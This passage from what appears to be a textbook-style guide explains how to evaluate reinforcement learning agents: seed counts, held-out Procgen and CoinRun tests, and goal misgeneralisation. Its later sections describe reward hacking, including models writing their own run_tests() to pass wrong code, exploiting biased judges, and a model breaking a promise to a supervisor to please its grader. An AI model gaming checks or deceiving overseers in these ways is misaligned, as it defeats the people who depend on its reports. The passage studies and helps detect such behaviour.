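Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this spread for PPO and SAC, another common algorithm, with 100 runs on each of 59 robot-control tasks. They scored each run by its average return over the whole of training, so both slow learning and a poor final policy lowered the score. Only about 32% of the results were consistent with a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve that the standard deviation summarizes well. Many of the others had a long tail or two peaks.

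On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of the PPO runs failed and scored close to zero. The usual band of one standard deviation on either side of the mean didn't reach them. A simplified version shows how that can happen. Suppose 70 runs score 800 and 30 score 0:

| Summary | Range | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for the mean | about 490 to 630 | Runs usually score around 560, though none did |
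| Mean plus or minus one standard deviation | about 190 to 930 | Even a poor run scores nearly 200 |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 0 to 800 | Some runs fail completely |

Tanaka and Mahmood recommend the 5th-to-95th-percentile range, divided by the range of possible scores so that results can be compared across tasks. They also suggest plotting every run's learning curve and highlighting the ones at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Averaging successful and failed runs can produce a curve unlike that of any individual run.

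The range of an algorithm's scores is only useful next to a median or some other measure of how well the agents do, because an algorithm that fails every time also has a narrow range. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore compared the ranges of four algorithms only on the 21 tasks where all of them had at least some fairly successful runs. PPO's range averaged 29% of the possible scores, while TD-MPC, which learns to predict its environment, averaged 12%. But TD-MPC did badly on 17 of the 48 tasks in the wider comparison, even in its better runs.

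Estimating percentiles also takes a fair number of runs. With five, the 5th and 95th percentiles are close to the worst and best scores, so it is simpler to plot all five. If 30% of runs fail, a team that trains five agents has a 17% chance of seeing no failures ($0.7^5$). If 5% fail, that chance is 77%, and the team would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### How many seeds are enough

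Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly uncertainty shrinks as seeds are added in *CRAX*, a fast benchmark for robots that must respect safety limits. They trained eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds each. The 95% interval extended about 90% of the mean in each direction with two seeds, 40% with three, and 22% with five. For an average score of 100, the interval runs from 10 to 190 with two seeds and from 78 to 122 with five.

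Improvement was slow after that and varied a lot by task. With ten seeds, the margin was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest, where agents sometimes failed to learn anything useful.

On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. A researcher who keeps adding seeds until the interval looks narrow enough will sometimes stop at just such a coincidence. It is safer to choose the number beforehand, with a formula that Verma gives for comparing two methods:

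$$n \approx \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of seeds for each method, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, and $\Delta$ is the smallest real difference the evaluator wants to detect. The usual values are $z_\alpha = 1.96$, which limits false alarms to 5% when the methods are equally good, and $z_\beta = 0.84$, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size $\Delta$.

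In Verma's work on language models, $\sigma$ was about 0.05, or 5 percentage points of accuracy. The middle column below shows the number of seeds this implies, with noisier and steadier methods on either side:

| Gain to detect | $\sigma$ = 10 points | $\sigma$ = 5 points | $\sigma$ = 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 63 | 16 | 3 |
| 3 points | 175 | 44 | 7 |
| 2 points | 393 | 99 | 16 |

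The table's figures are seeds per method, so with $\sigma$ at 5 points, a fair test of a 2-point gain takes nearly 200 training runs in total. Testing for a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. Verma concludes that most small gains in published work, which often rest on one to three seeds, would not pass this test. The formula uses a normal approximation, which underestimates the seeds needed when the number is small, so three seeds are rarely enough even where the table gives a figure that low.

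The value of $\sigma$ must come from complete, separate training runs. Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints in one run, or the sampling error from a limited set of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model repeatedly with the same recipe and different seeds, and found that the variance between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that papers usually quote. This was supervised training on example texts, so the ratio may be different for reinforcement learning.

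A pilot study of a few runs gives only a rough estimate of $\sigma$. If five runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 14, even if the scores are normally distributed. Detecting a 5-point gain could then take anywhere from 6 to about 130 seeds, instead of the 16 calculated from the pilot estimate. It makes sense to plan with a value of $\sigma$ toward the high end of the plausible range.

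Some methods seem much steadier than Verma's. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a language-model agent for machine-learning work with two methods and three seeds each, and the standard deviations were between 0.6 and 1.0 points. On tasks unlike those in training, one method averaged 48% and the other 43%. The better method's worst run beat the other's best run by 3 points, so the result looks solid despite the few seeds. However, all the runs started from the same fine-tuned model, so they don't show how much the results would change if the team also repeated the fine-tuning.

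Reducing $\sigma$ can take less compute than adding seeds. In one of Verma's experiments, storing the model in a compressed 4-bit format cut the standard deviation to about a third, which reduced the seeds needed for one claim from 56 to about 7. Compression may not do the same elsewhere, but it is worth checking whether a small change to the set-up makes runs more consistent.

### Equal tuning, then fresh seeds

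If poorly chosen hyperparameters make a comparison unfair, running more seeds can't fix it and may only give a more precise estimate of the wrong ranking. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before the run, such as PPO's clipping limit, which restricts how far each update may move the policy. On a block-pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues lowered this limit from 0.3 to 0.1 in three PPO-based algorithms. The algorithms' scores rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, overtaking FOCOPS, which had been ahead.

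Researchers usually know their own method best and spend the most time tuning it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises tuning the competing methods with at least as much care and computing power, and stating how much tuning each method received.

*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) is a good example of a fair comparison. It gave each method 30 attempts at finding good settings and trained agents with 20 seeds in each attempt. It then took each method's best settings and trained 100 new agents with fresh seeds for the final comparison (50 on one task, where memory ran short). The comparison still wasn't perfectly equal, because the new method had two more settings to adjust than the algorithm it built on, so its 30 attempts had to cover more possibilities.

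The fresh seeds matter because the winning settings' score is partly due to luck. Suppose all 30 candidate settings are equally good, with a true average score of 500 and a standard deviation of 50 between runs. The best of the 30 will appear to average about 523 with 20 seeds each, or about 602 with one seed each. Rerunning the winner on fresh seeds will give an estimate of 500 on average.

The amount of tuning can also determine which method wins. This is a particular problem in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data, often because trial and error in the real environment is expensive or dangerous. Even so, researchers have tested many versions of their agents there before choosing one to report. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) found that the preference between two algorithms reversed once the user could test eight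 or more policies.

*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting performance at every tuning budget. The researchers train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from a fixed range and record each policy's returns over many episodes. A program then repeatedly picks eight of the policies and simulates a user who tests them one episode at a time and keeps whichever looks best. The resulting curve plots the chosen policy's true average return against the number of test episodes.

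None of the ten existing algorithms tested was reliably the best across nine datasets. The curves didn't always rise with more tests, because some policies were worse on average but occasionally had a very high return, and for a while extra tests made the simulated user more likely to pick one of them. A user who can run only a few tests may therefore need a different method from one who can run hundreds.

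### What a tight interval leaves open

A narrow interval means that the result would probably be similar if someone repeated the experiment with new seeds and kept everything else the same, including the tasks, code and test conditions.

Agarwal and colleagues resampled the games as well as the runs to estimate how a method would do on a different set of games. This made the confidence intervals much wider. The calculation still assumes that the new games resemble the old ones.

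A method's results on one kind of task may not carry over to others. Jackson and colleagues tested several offline methods, including three that learn a model of their environment. The developers of those three had evaluated them only on simulated walking and running. On every dataset of another kind, all three finished sixth or lower out of ten and did no better than imitating the recorded behaviour.

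New seeds don't help if every run has the same gap in its experience. In the two-corridor task described earlier, a hundred agents could all learn to go left. Their training scores would be identical, so the interval would have no width, but all hundred would fail if the reward moved to the right.

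## Testing on conditions the agent has not seen

An agent that keeps meeting the same situations can earn a high return by memorizing what to do in each one. If a video-game level always starts the same way and always responds identically to the same inputs, a fixed list of button presses is enough to finish it. Repeating the test on that level can't reveal memorization, because a memorized sequence and a general skill get the same score. The evaluator has to change the conditions and check whether the score drops.

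Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on video games whose levels always came in the same order. An agent moved on when it finished a level and went back to the first level if it failed. This is roughly how researchers had long trained agents on Atari games. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers switched to random sequences of levels, the scores collapsed, showing that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

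### Setting up a held-out test

A held-out test uses conditions that the experimenter has kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the difference between the scores on the two sets:

$$\text{gap} = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{test}}(\pi)$$

An agent that solves 95% of its training levels and 70% of the held-out ones has a gap of 25 percentage points.

Many games for research come with a generator, a program that builds a different level for each number it receives. This makes new test levels almost free:

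1. List what may change between episodes and what stays fixed. For a delivery robot, the floor plan and the load might vary while the motors stay the same. The result will cover only the things that varied.
2. Divide the levels into three sets, for example levels 0 to 499 for training, 10,000 to 10,999 for tuning, and 20,000 to 29,999 for the final test. Use the tuning set to choose settings and checkpoints, and leave the final set alone until those choices are made.
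3. Freeze the policy and test it on both the training levels and the final set, with the same code, time limit and rule for choosing actions.
4. Use many levels, not many attempts at a few. A thousand episodes on ten levels still sample only ten levels.
5. Report both scores as well as the gap. An agent that solves 10% of the levels in each set has a gap of zero.

### CoinRun and Procgen

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) measures this gap with CoinRun, a platform game built for the purpose. The player starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the right end. The team trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on a practically unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, and the team repeated the experiment with five seeds, using new training levels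 each time. Each score is an average over 10,000 episodes, with no further learning.

The table shows the percentage of levels solved by agents with a three-layer network and with a deeper one called IMPALA:

| Training levels | Three-layer: training | Three-layer: test | Gap | IMPALA: training | IMPALA: test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
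| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

Training scores can mislead, because the agents trained on only 100 levels score highest in training but fail a third of new levels. The gap between training and test scores can also mislead. It is almost the same for the three-layer network trained on 16,000 levels and IMPALA trained on 4,000, yet IMPALA's success rate on new levels is 8 percentage points higher.

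The number of training levels an agent needs to generalize depends on the game. With 8,000 training levels, the gap between IMPALA's training and test performance was under 1 point in CoinRun but 15 points in a maze game from the same study.

The 2019 study expanded the test to 16 games, including CoinRun, and named the set Procgen. The standard protocol is to train on 500 levels of a game, or 200 in easy mode, and test on the full range of levels the generator can produce. In most of the games, agents did much worse on new levels, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. Cobbe and colleagues note that a few games had small gaps only because the agents played badly on both training and test levels.

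Researchers still use this design. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on levels 0 to 199 and tests on levels 200 and above. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) uses the same kind of test on policies that learned by copying demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. It compares two policies on Procgen's maze and heist games. Both scored close to the maximum on 200 training levels, and only their scores on unseen levels distinguished them.

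### Comparing the score with random play

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that the gap between scores on training and held-out levels is hard to interpret without knowing how well random play would do. In heist, which gives a reward of 10 for a completed level and 0 otherwise, agents averaged 6.94 on their training levels and 3.00 on held-out ones. A player choosing buttons at random averaged 3.54 and 3.15, so the agents did no better than chance on new levels, even though their scores alone would suggest that they had kept a little under half of their skill.

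The rule for choosing actions also affects scores on held-out levels. In the game miner, agents that sampled actions from their own probabilities averaged 5.93 on these levels, compared with 1.17 for random play. The same agents averaged 0.60 when they always took their most likely action. This greedy rule had a smaller gap between training and held-out scores, 0.61 instead of 1.55, because it did badly on both sets of levels. Comparing only the gaps would therefore have favored the worse rule.

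The choice of test levels can also change a conclusion. Keshari compared two networks on three random draws of held-out heist levels. The p-values ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so a researcher who used only one draw could have found the difference significant or not, depending on the draw. Evaluators should therefore use several draws. They should also fix and publish them, because Procgen makes a new draw each time unless the user fixes it.

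Published code often leaves such choices unstated. Keshari checked 12 Procgen codebases and found that 11 tested on held-out levels. Six of those 11 reported a running average of scores from different points in training instead of the score of one saved policy.

### New samples and changes outside the range

Testing an agent on new levels from the same generator shows whether it can handle other levels of that kind, but not how it behaves in conditions the generator never produces. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes several kinds of test that a single "unseen" score would combine.

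Suppose a robot trains in simulation with floor friction between 0.4 and 0.8 and loads of up to 5 kg. A test at a friction of 0.53 with 2.7 kg is interpolation, even if that exact pair never came up in training. A friction of 0.2 or a load of 8 kg requires extrapolation. If training instead varied the load only on a normal floor and friction only with an empty robot, then a heavy load on a slippery floor is a new combination of familiar values. The robot could pass one of these tests and fail the others, so each needs its own score. Evaluators can hold out opponents from training in the same way.

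One way to test an agent outside a generator's range is to take the test conditions from another source. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) trained agents on generated laser-tag arenas and racetracks, then tested them on human-designed arenas and Formula 1 circuits.

An evaluator can also change the rules. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) created more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games by altering each game's memory as it ran. Most of the variations make the game easier or no harder. In one version of the table-tennis game Pong, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. This should not make the game harder, but earlier research had found that agents judge where the ball is from the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball.

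On 17 games, every type of agent scored lower overall on the altered versions, but by varying amounts. Agents that used a list of objects instead of raw pixels lost about 20%, and agents with the IMPALA network still beat the human reference score on average. Blüml and colleagues also tested 128 people on 15 games and report that people adapted far better than the agents.

The people and agents weren't tested under quite the same conditions, because people could keep learning the whole time and the agents could not. People practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15. The result shows that a small change can ruin a frozen policy's performance, but it doesn't separate what people already understood from what they learned while playing.

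### The same network with new addresses

Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, tested how changing only the numerical addresses of machines and subnetworks affects agents that attack a simulated office network. An agent has 100 steps to find a server, take control of it and copy data out. The agents trained on five versions of the network with different addresses and were tested on a sixth. Most had learning switched off during the test.

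One agent, DDQN, won 100% of its games on the five training networks but none on a sixth network it had not trained on, where random play won 6%. It used a language model to convert each description of the network into numbers, and those numbers changed greatly when the addresses changed, even if the situation was the same.

However, a later part of the same paper also reports a zero win rate for DDQN on a familiar network. The agent trained on the five networks one after another, so it may have mastered each and then forgotten it. If so, its failure on the sixth network is not clear evidence of how it handles new addresses. Testing the agent on all five networks at the end of training, with its weights frozen, would show whether it had forgotten them.

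Results for a second agent, DQN, show that part of the drop between training and testing can occur even when the network stays the same. When the better of its two versions trained and was tested on the same network, it won 51.5% of its games in training and 35.4% in the frozen test. When it trained on five networks and faced the sixth, it won 2.5%. DQN's inputs left out the addresses, so memorized addresses can't directly explain its failure on the sixth network, and the held-out test alone doesn't identify the cause.

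Other agents did much better on the new addresses. One that identified machines by their role and services won 65.5% of its games. A language model that received instructions but no training in the game won 95%. These agents had very different advantages, so we can't tell from the ranking what helped. Another agent won 40%, but only after 150 practice episodes on the new network, so its score doesn't measure how well it plays there without further training.

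A hybrid of two kinds of language model won almost as often on the new network (51.6%) as on a familiar one (52.2%). But its average game grew from 40 steps to 58, which the win rate does not reflect. All these results come from one unseen set of addresses in one scenario, and Ondřej and colleagues recommend testing on more.

### The moved coin

In the original CoinRun, the coin is at the right end of every level, in both training and testing. An agent that runs to the right end therefore gets the same score as one that looks for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin in its usual place, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided monsters and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

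Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

An overall score can hide this difference. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels. A simple program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.5%, because the coin was often in its path. The agent's score therefore doesn't show whether it was looking for coins and often failing to reach them, or just moving right. In one recorded level, it passed the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

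The evaluator can catch this by recording what happened in each episode. Suppose two agents each collect 59 coins in 100 levels:

| Agent | Got the coin | Died or got stuck | Reached the end without the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59 | 39 | 2 |
| B | 59 | 3 | 38 |

Agent A needs to get better at surviving. Agent B already survives, and more training on the same kind of level would probably make it better at running past the coin.

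Adding varied levels to the training set can help. In experiments by Langosco and colleagues, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to handle coins anywhere.

But these figures don't carry over to other tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on three maze tasks, including one where the cheese was usually in a corner. With standard training, agents in two of the tasks kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, about 1% was enough.

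An evaluator should list the features that always accompany the reward in training, such as a position or a colour, and build test levels that separate them. The designers also have to say which feature defines the goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent usually went to the gem, which is a mistake only if the designers wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow objects.

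### How held-out tests go wrong

Every time a team changes its method after looking at the test score, the test set becomes a little more like a training set. The best version's score is then partly due to luck, as it is when a team picks the best of many settings. If a generator produces the levels, the team can correct for this by testing the winning version on levels that nobody has used before.

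Testing on new levels of the same games doesn't show whether a team has tuned its method to those games. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 Procgen competition whose organizers created four extra games and used them to judge the entries. A method that worked only on the 16 public games would have done badly on the extra ones.

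Test levels can also be too similar to the training levels. If a generator can make only 1,000 different mazes and an agent has memorized 500 of them, about half of the "new" mazes will be repeats. An agent that solves all the repeats and 20% of the others will score 60%, three times its success rate on unfamiliar mazes. The evaluator should compare the mazes themselves, ignoring superficial differences such as colour, and remove the repeats from the test set. Removing repeats would not have exposed the problem with the CoinRun agents, however, because their test levels had new layouts but kept the coin in the same place.

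An agent can have a high average score and still do badly in some conditions. CoinRun's level generator chooses among three difficulty settings with equal probability, so an agent that solves every level at the two easier settings and 70% at the hardest will average 90%. If the agent will mostly face hard levels in use, 70% is the more useful figure.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built 122 mazes for their cheese task, with the same walls and starting point but the cheese in different places. They coloured each square on a map by the agent's return when the cheese was there. The map shows where the agent fails, which an average over random mazes would not.

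Each group needs enough levels of its own. In a test of 100 CoinRun levels, only about 33 will be at the hardest setting, and a score of 70% on those has a margin of error of about 16 points. Choosing the groups before the test is best, because anyone who checks enough groups afterwards will find one that looks bad by chance.

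## Checking that the reward still measures the task

In 2016 the AI company OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a motorboat racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean the agent had raced well. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent instead found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove in circles to hit them repeatedly. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

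The game score was a proxy reward, a number that the training program can compute and that stands in for the performance the designers want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy without doing the intended task. More seeds, frozen checkpoints and new levels don't help if the scoring rule stays the same, because an evaluator who counts points would still rate the circling boat above one that wins races. (The moved coin was a different problem, since the reward there was correct in training.)

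Designers often use proxies because the true goal is hard to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues note that a reward that matches the goal exactly is often sparse, for example 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so experts replace it with a denser one found by trial and error. An agent that is too early in training to reach the finish line can still hit a few targets and learn from the reward for them. For essays or medical advice, there may be no program that can compute the true quality.

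### Why a sensible proxy can fail

Suppose an agent has three possible behaviours, and the proxy ranks them in the right order:

| Behaviour | Intended performance | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 10 |
| A or C, by coin toss | 5 | 5 |

An agent that switches from always choosing B to tossing a coin between A and C raises its proxy reward from 1 to 5, while its performance on the intended task falls from 9 to 5.

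*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) proves that this is a general problem. If an agent can mix its behaviours freely, two reward functions can avoid such conflicts only if they duplicate each other or one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but training may not find it. In this example, an agent that learned to choose C every time would do well on both reward functions. The evaluator therefore has to measure what happens in the run itself.

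### Plotting a separate measure beside the reward

1. Choose a measure of the intended performance and keep it out of the reward. For the boat, it could be the share of races finished. For a language model learning mathematics, it could be accuracy on questions with known answers. It can be slow or expensive, because it only has to run occasionally.
2. Apply it to frozen checkpoints throughout the run, and plot the results beside the reward.
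3. If the reward rises while the separate measure stalls or falls, first rule out a mismatch between the training and test settings. Then read samples from before and after the two curves part, starting with the samples that earned the most reward.
4. Stop training, or go back to the checkpoint that did best on the separate measure. Test that checkpoint again on fresh questions.
5. Repair the reward before training further. An earlier checkpoint avoids the damage, but the same fault will still be there in the next run.

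Verma describes a language model that answers questions with the help of a search tool. The reward gave points for correct answers and for using words from the retrieved passages, and subtracted points for too many searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands. At step 500, the model gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had climbed to about 0.50, but held-out accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. Training collapsed around step 1,302, with answers running into the length limit. After Verma doubled the limit, training collapsed again at step 1,416.

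If each checkpoint answers a separate set of 500 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, so a fall of 6.9 points stands out. With only 100 questions each, the margin is about 12 points, and the same fall could be chance.

The fault lay in the way the reward added up. A wrong answer could still earn points for good habits, and good habits were easier to learn than correct answers. Verma's repair was to make those points depend on correctness:

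$$r = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,b$$

Here $F$ measures the word overlap between the answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1, $b$ is the total for the other habits, and $\sigma(F) = 1/(1+e^{-F})$. Suppose a completely wrong answer with good habits has $b = 0.4$, and a partly correct answer with $F = 0.3$ has $b = 0$. The old reward gave the wrong answer 0.4 and the partly correct one 0.3, while the new reward gives them 0 and 0.3. Verma reports that the hacking stopped, but warns that this fix doesn't suit a model that almost never gets anything right, because the extra points would almost never count.

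### When a language model gives the reward

Developers often train language models on scores from another model, the judge, which marks each answer against written criteria. Reward hacking is hard to spot here because nobody has the true score. To get a score they could compare against, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bias deliberately. One judge gave an ordinary score, and a second added 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature (certain words, a fixed layout, a blessing or praise for itself). They trained the model on the total and tracked the ordinary score separately.

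They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with one bonus at a time on two sets of prompts, one about following instructions and the other about health. In six of the eight settings, the total kept climbing while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the model didn't learn to exploit the bonus during the run, perhaps because the rewarded feature was too rare in that kind of answer. The ordinary judge may also have had biases, so its score is only a reference point for quality.

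A model can also grade its own answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) had a model solve school mathematics problems, then asked the same model whether each answer was correct. The reward increased with the probability the model assigned to the reply "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training with the true answers.

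The researchers continued training far beyond that point, and accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct and many repetitions of the final number. Someone who saw only the first part of the run would have concluded that the method worked.

Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the model being trained found wording that most of them accepted. Giving the judge the correct answers to some training questions before asking for its verdicts worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable when Rentschler and Roberts did this for 10% of the questions, and fell only slightly when they did it for 1%.

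Once those answers help set the reward, they can't also serve as the separate measure, so the evaluator needs other questions with known answers. The experiment also used problems where the correct answer is a whole number, so it doesn't show that a few marked examples would help as much with essays.

### When hacking begins

For *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs in which language models learned to solve programming problems. In most of them, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but didn't show the function. The model could write its own run_tests() that accepted anything, and earn full reward for a wrong solution. Deng and colleagues counted hacking as starting at the first step where at least half of the sampled answers exploited this loophole.

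A model that hacked more often before training didn't always reach that point sooner. The timing also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts at each one. More attempts could make it happen earlier. If one answer in 1,000 is a hack, a training step with 256 answers has a 23% chance of including at least one, and a step with 1,024 has a 64% chance. Once a hack appears and earns a high reward, training makes it more common.

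Repeated runs with the same settings varied too. When the researchers used the median onset of hacking in five runs to predict the median in five more, the average error was 24%. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, had an average error of 11%. They also used it to choose four new problem orders. These delayed hacking by 97% on average compared with four ordinary orders, which is useful but doesn't close the loophole.

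The biased-judge runs varied even more, with hacking beginning anywhere from step 68 to step 478. On each set of prompts, it began earliest with the features that already tended to appear in good answers. The two self-praise runs would have passed a check at step 400, but hacking was established in both before step 480. So one clean check early in training is weak evidence that hacking won't occur, and so is a clean run with slightly different settings.

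The onset steps in the two studies aren't comparable because Wang and colleagues used a much lower threshold. A run could meet it when 15% to 30% of its highest-scoring answers showed the feature and the two scores had begun to separate. An evaluator who wants to prevent hacking should also use a low threshold, because by the time half of all answers are hacks, the model has been learning from them for some time.

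### Using a model to read the samples

A large run produces far more text than people can read, so developers use language models to look for hacking. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six off-the-shelf models on 5,021 labelled examples. It reports AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean answer. The six models scored between 0.817 and 0.962, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

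At the same cut-off, the models wrongly flagged between 2.2% (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) and 35.3% (GPT-5 Nano) of clean answers. Even the lower rate causes many false alarms when hacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are hacks and the detector catches 90 of them. With a 2.2% false-alarm rate, it also flags about 218 clean answers, so someone has to read about 308 flagged answers, fewer than a third of which are hacks.

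Four of the stronger detectors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of long transcripts of agents using tools, and the share of hacks they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. Length may not be the cause, because those datasets also differ from the others in their tasks and labelling. Even so, the overall figure isn't a reliable guide for a team that trains tool-using agents.

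Small changes to a detector's input can also affect its performance. Removing the agent's written reasoning from the transcript raised one detector's AUROC from 0.779 to 0.849 and lowered another's from 0.977 to 0.950. It therefore makes sense to test a detector on labelled samples from the kind of run it will check, in the exact format it will receive.

Comparing early samples with late ones also seems to help. On the six hacked runs from the biased-judge study, monitors that checked each step in isolation missed three, even when given the reward. An agent that Wang and colleagues built to compare checkpoints found all six, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps. But every run in that comparison contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure the agent's false-alarm rate.

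### When the separate measure is wrong too

The separate measure can have the same weakness as the reward. Wang and colleagues gave their trained models a test of the skill they had practised, and also Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers:

| Training | Practised skill | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| *Instruction following:* before training | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| No bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 |
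| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bonus for a fixed layout | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| *Health:* before training | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| No bonus | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Bonus for a blessing | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 |

Every model that hacked did worse at its practised skill than the model trained without a bonus. Arena-Hard scores often didn't show this gap. After instruction training with the self-praise bonus, the model scored almost 10 points lower than the no-bonus model on the practised skill but 2 points higher on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge also rewards some of the features that earn the bonuses. The scores appear to come from single runs, so the small differences may be due to chance.

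One way to check for a shared weakness is to add the suspected trick to some ordinary answers and score them again. If a sentence of self-praise raises the score, the measure can't be trusted to detect self-praise. Strict measures have other faults. An exact-match test will mark "NYC" wrong if the expected answer is "New York City", so its score can fall when only the phrasing has changed. Two measures of different kinds are less likely to miss the same problem.

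### Whether the model follows the user or the grader

Even a sound measure can mislead if a model behaves well only because it believes the grader, the automated process that scores its answers, rewards good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looked for this by changing what models believed about the grader.

They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of the same model on them. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then solved the same programming tasks, and the researchers compared how often they used comprehensions:

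$$\text{gap} = P(\text{comprehension} \mid \text{grader rewards it}) - P(\text{comprehension} \mid \text{users prefer it})$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that follows users and near zero for one that ignores both users and the grader. The documents have to describe a conflict between what the grader rewards and what users want, because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may treat that as what users want too.

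Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, but the result makes a small gap hard to interpret.

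They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's lean towards the grader grew during the run, while the gaps between other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

A further experiment dealt with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set said the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

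| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finished tasks | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

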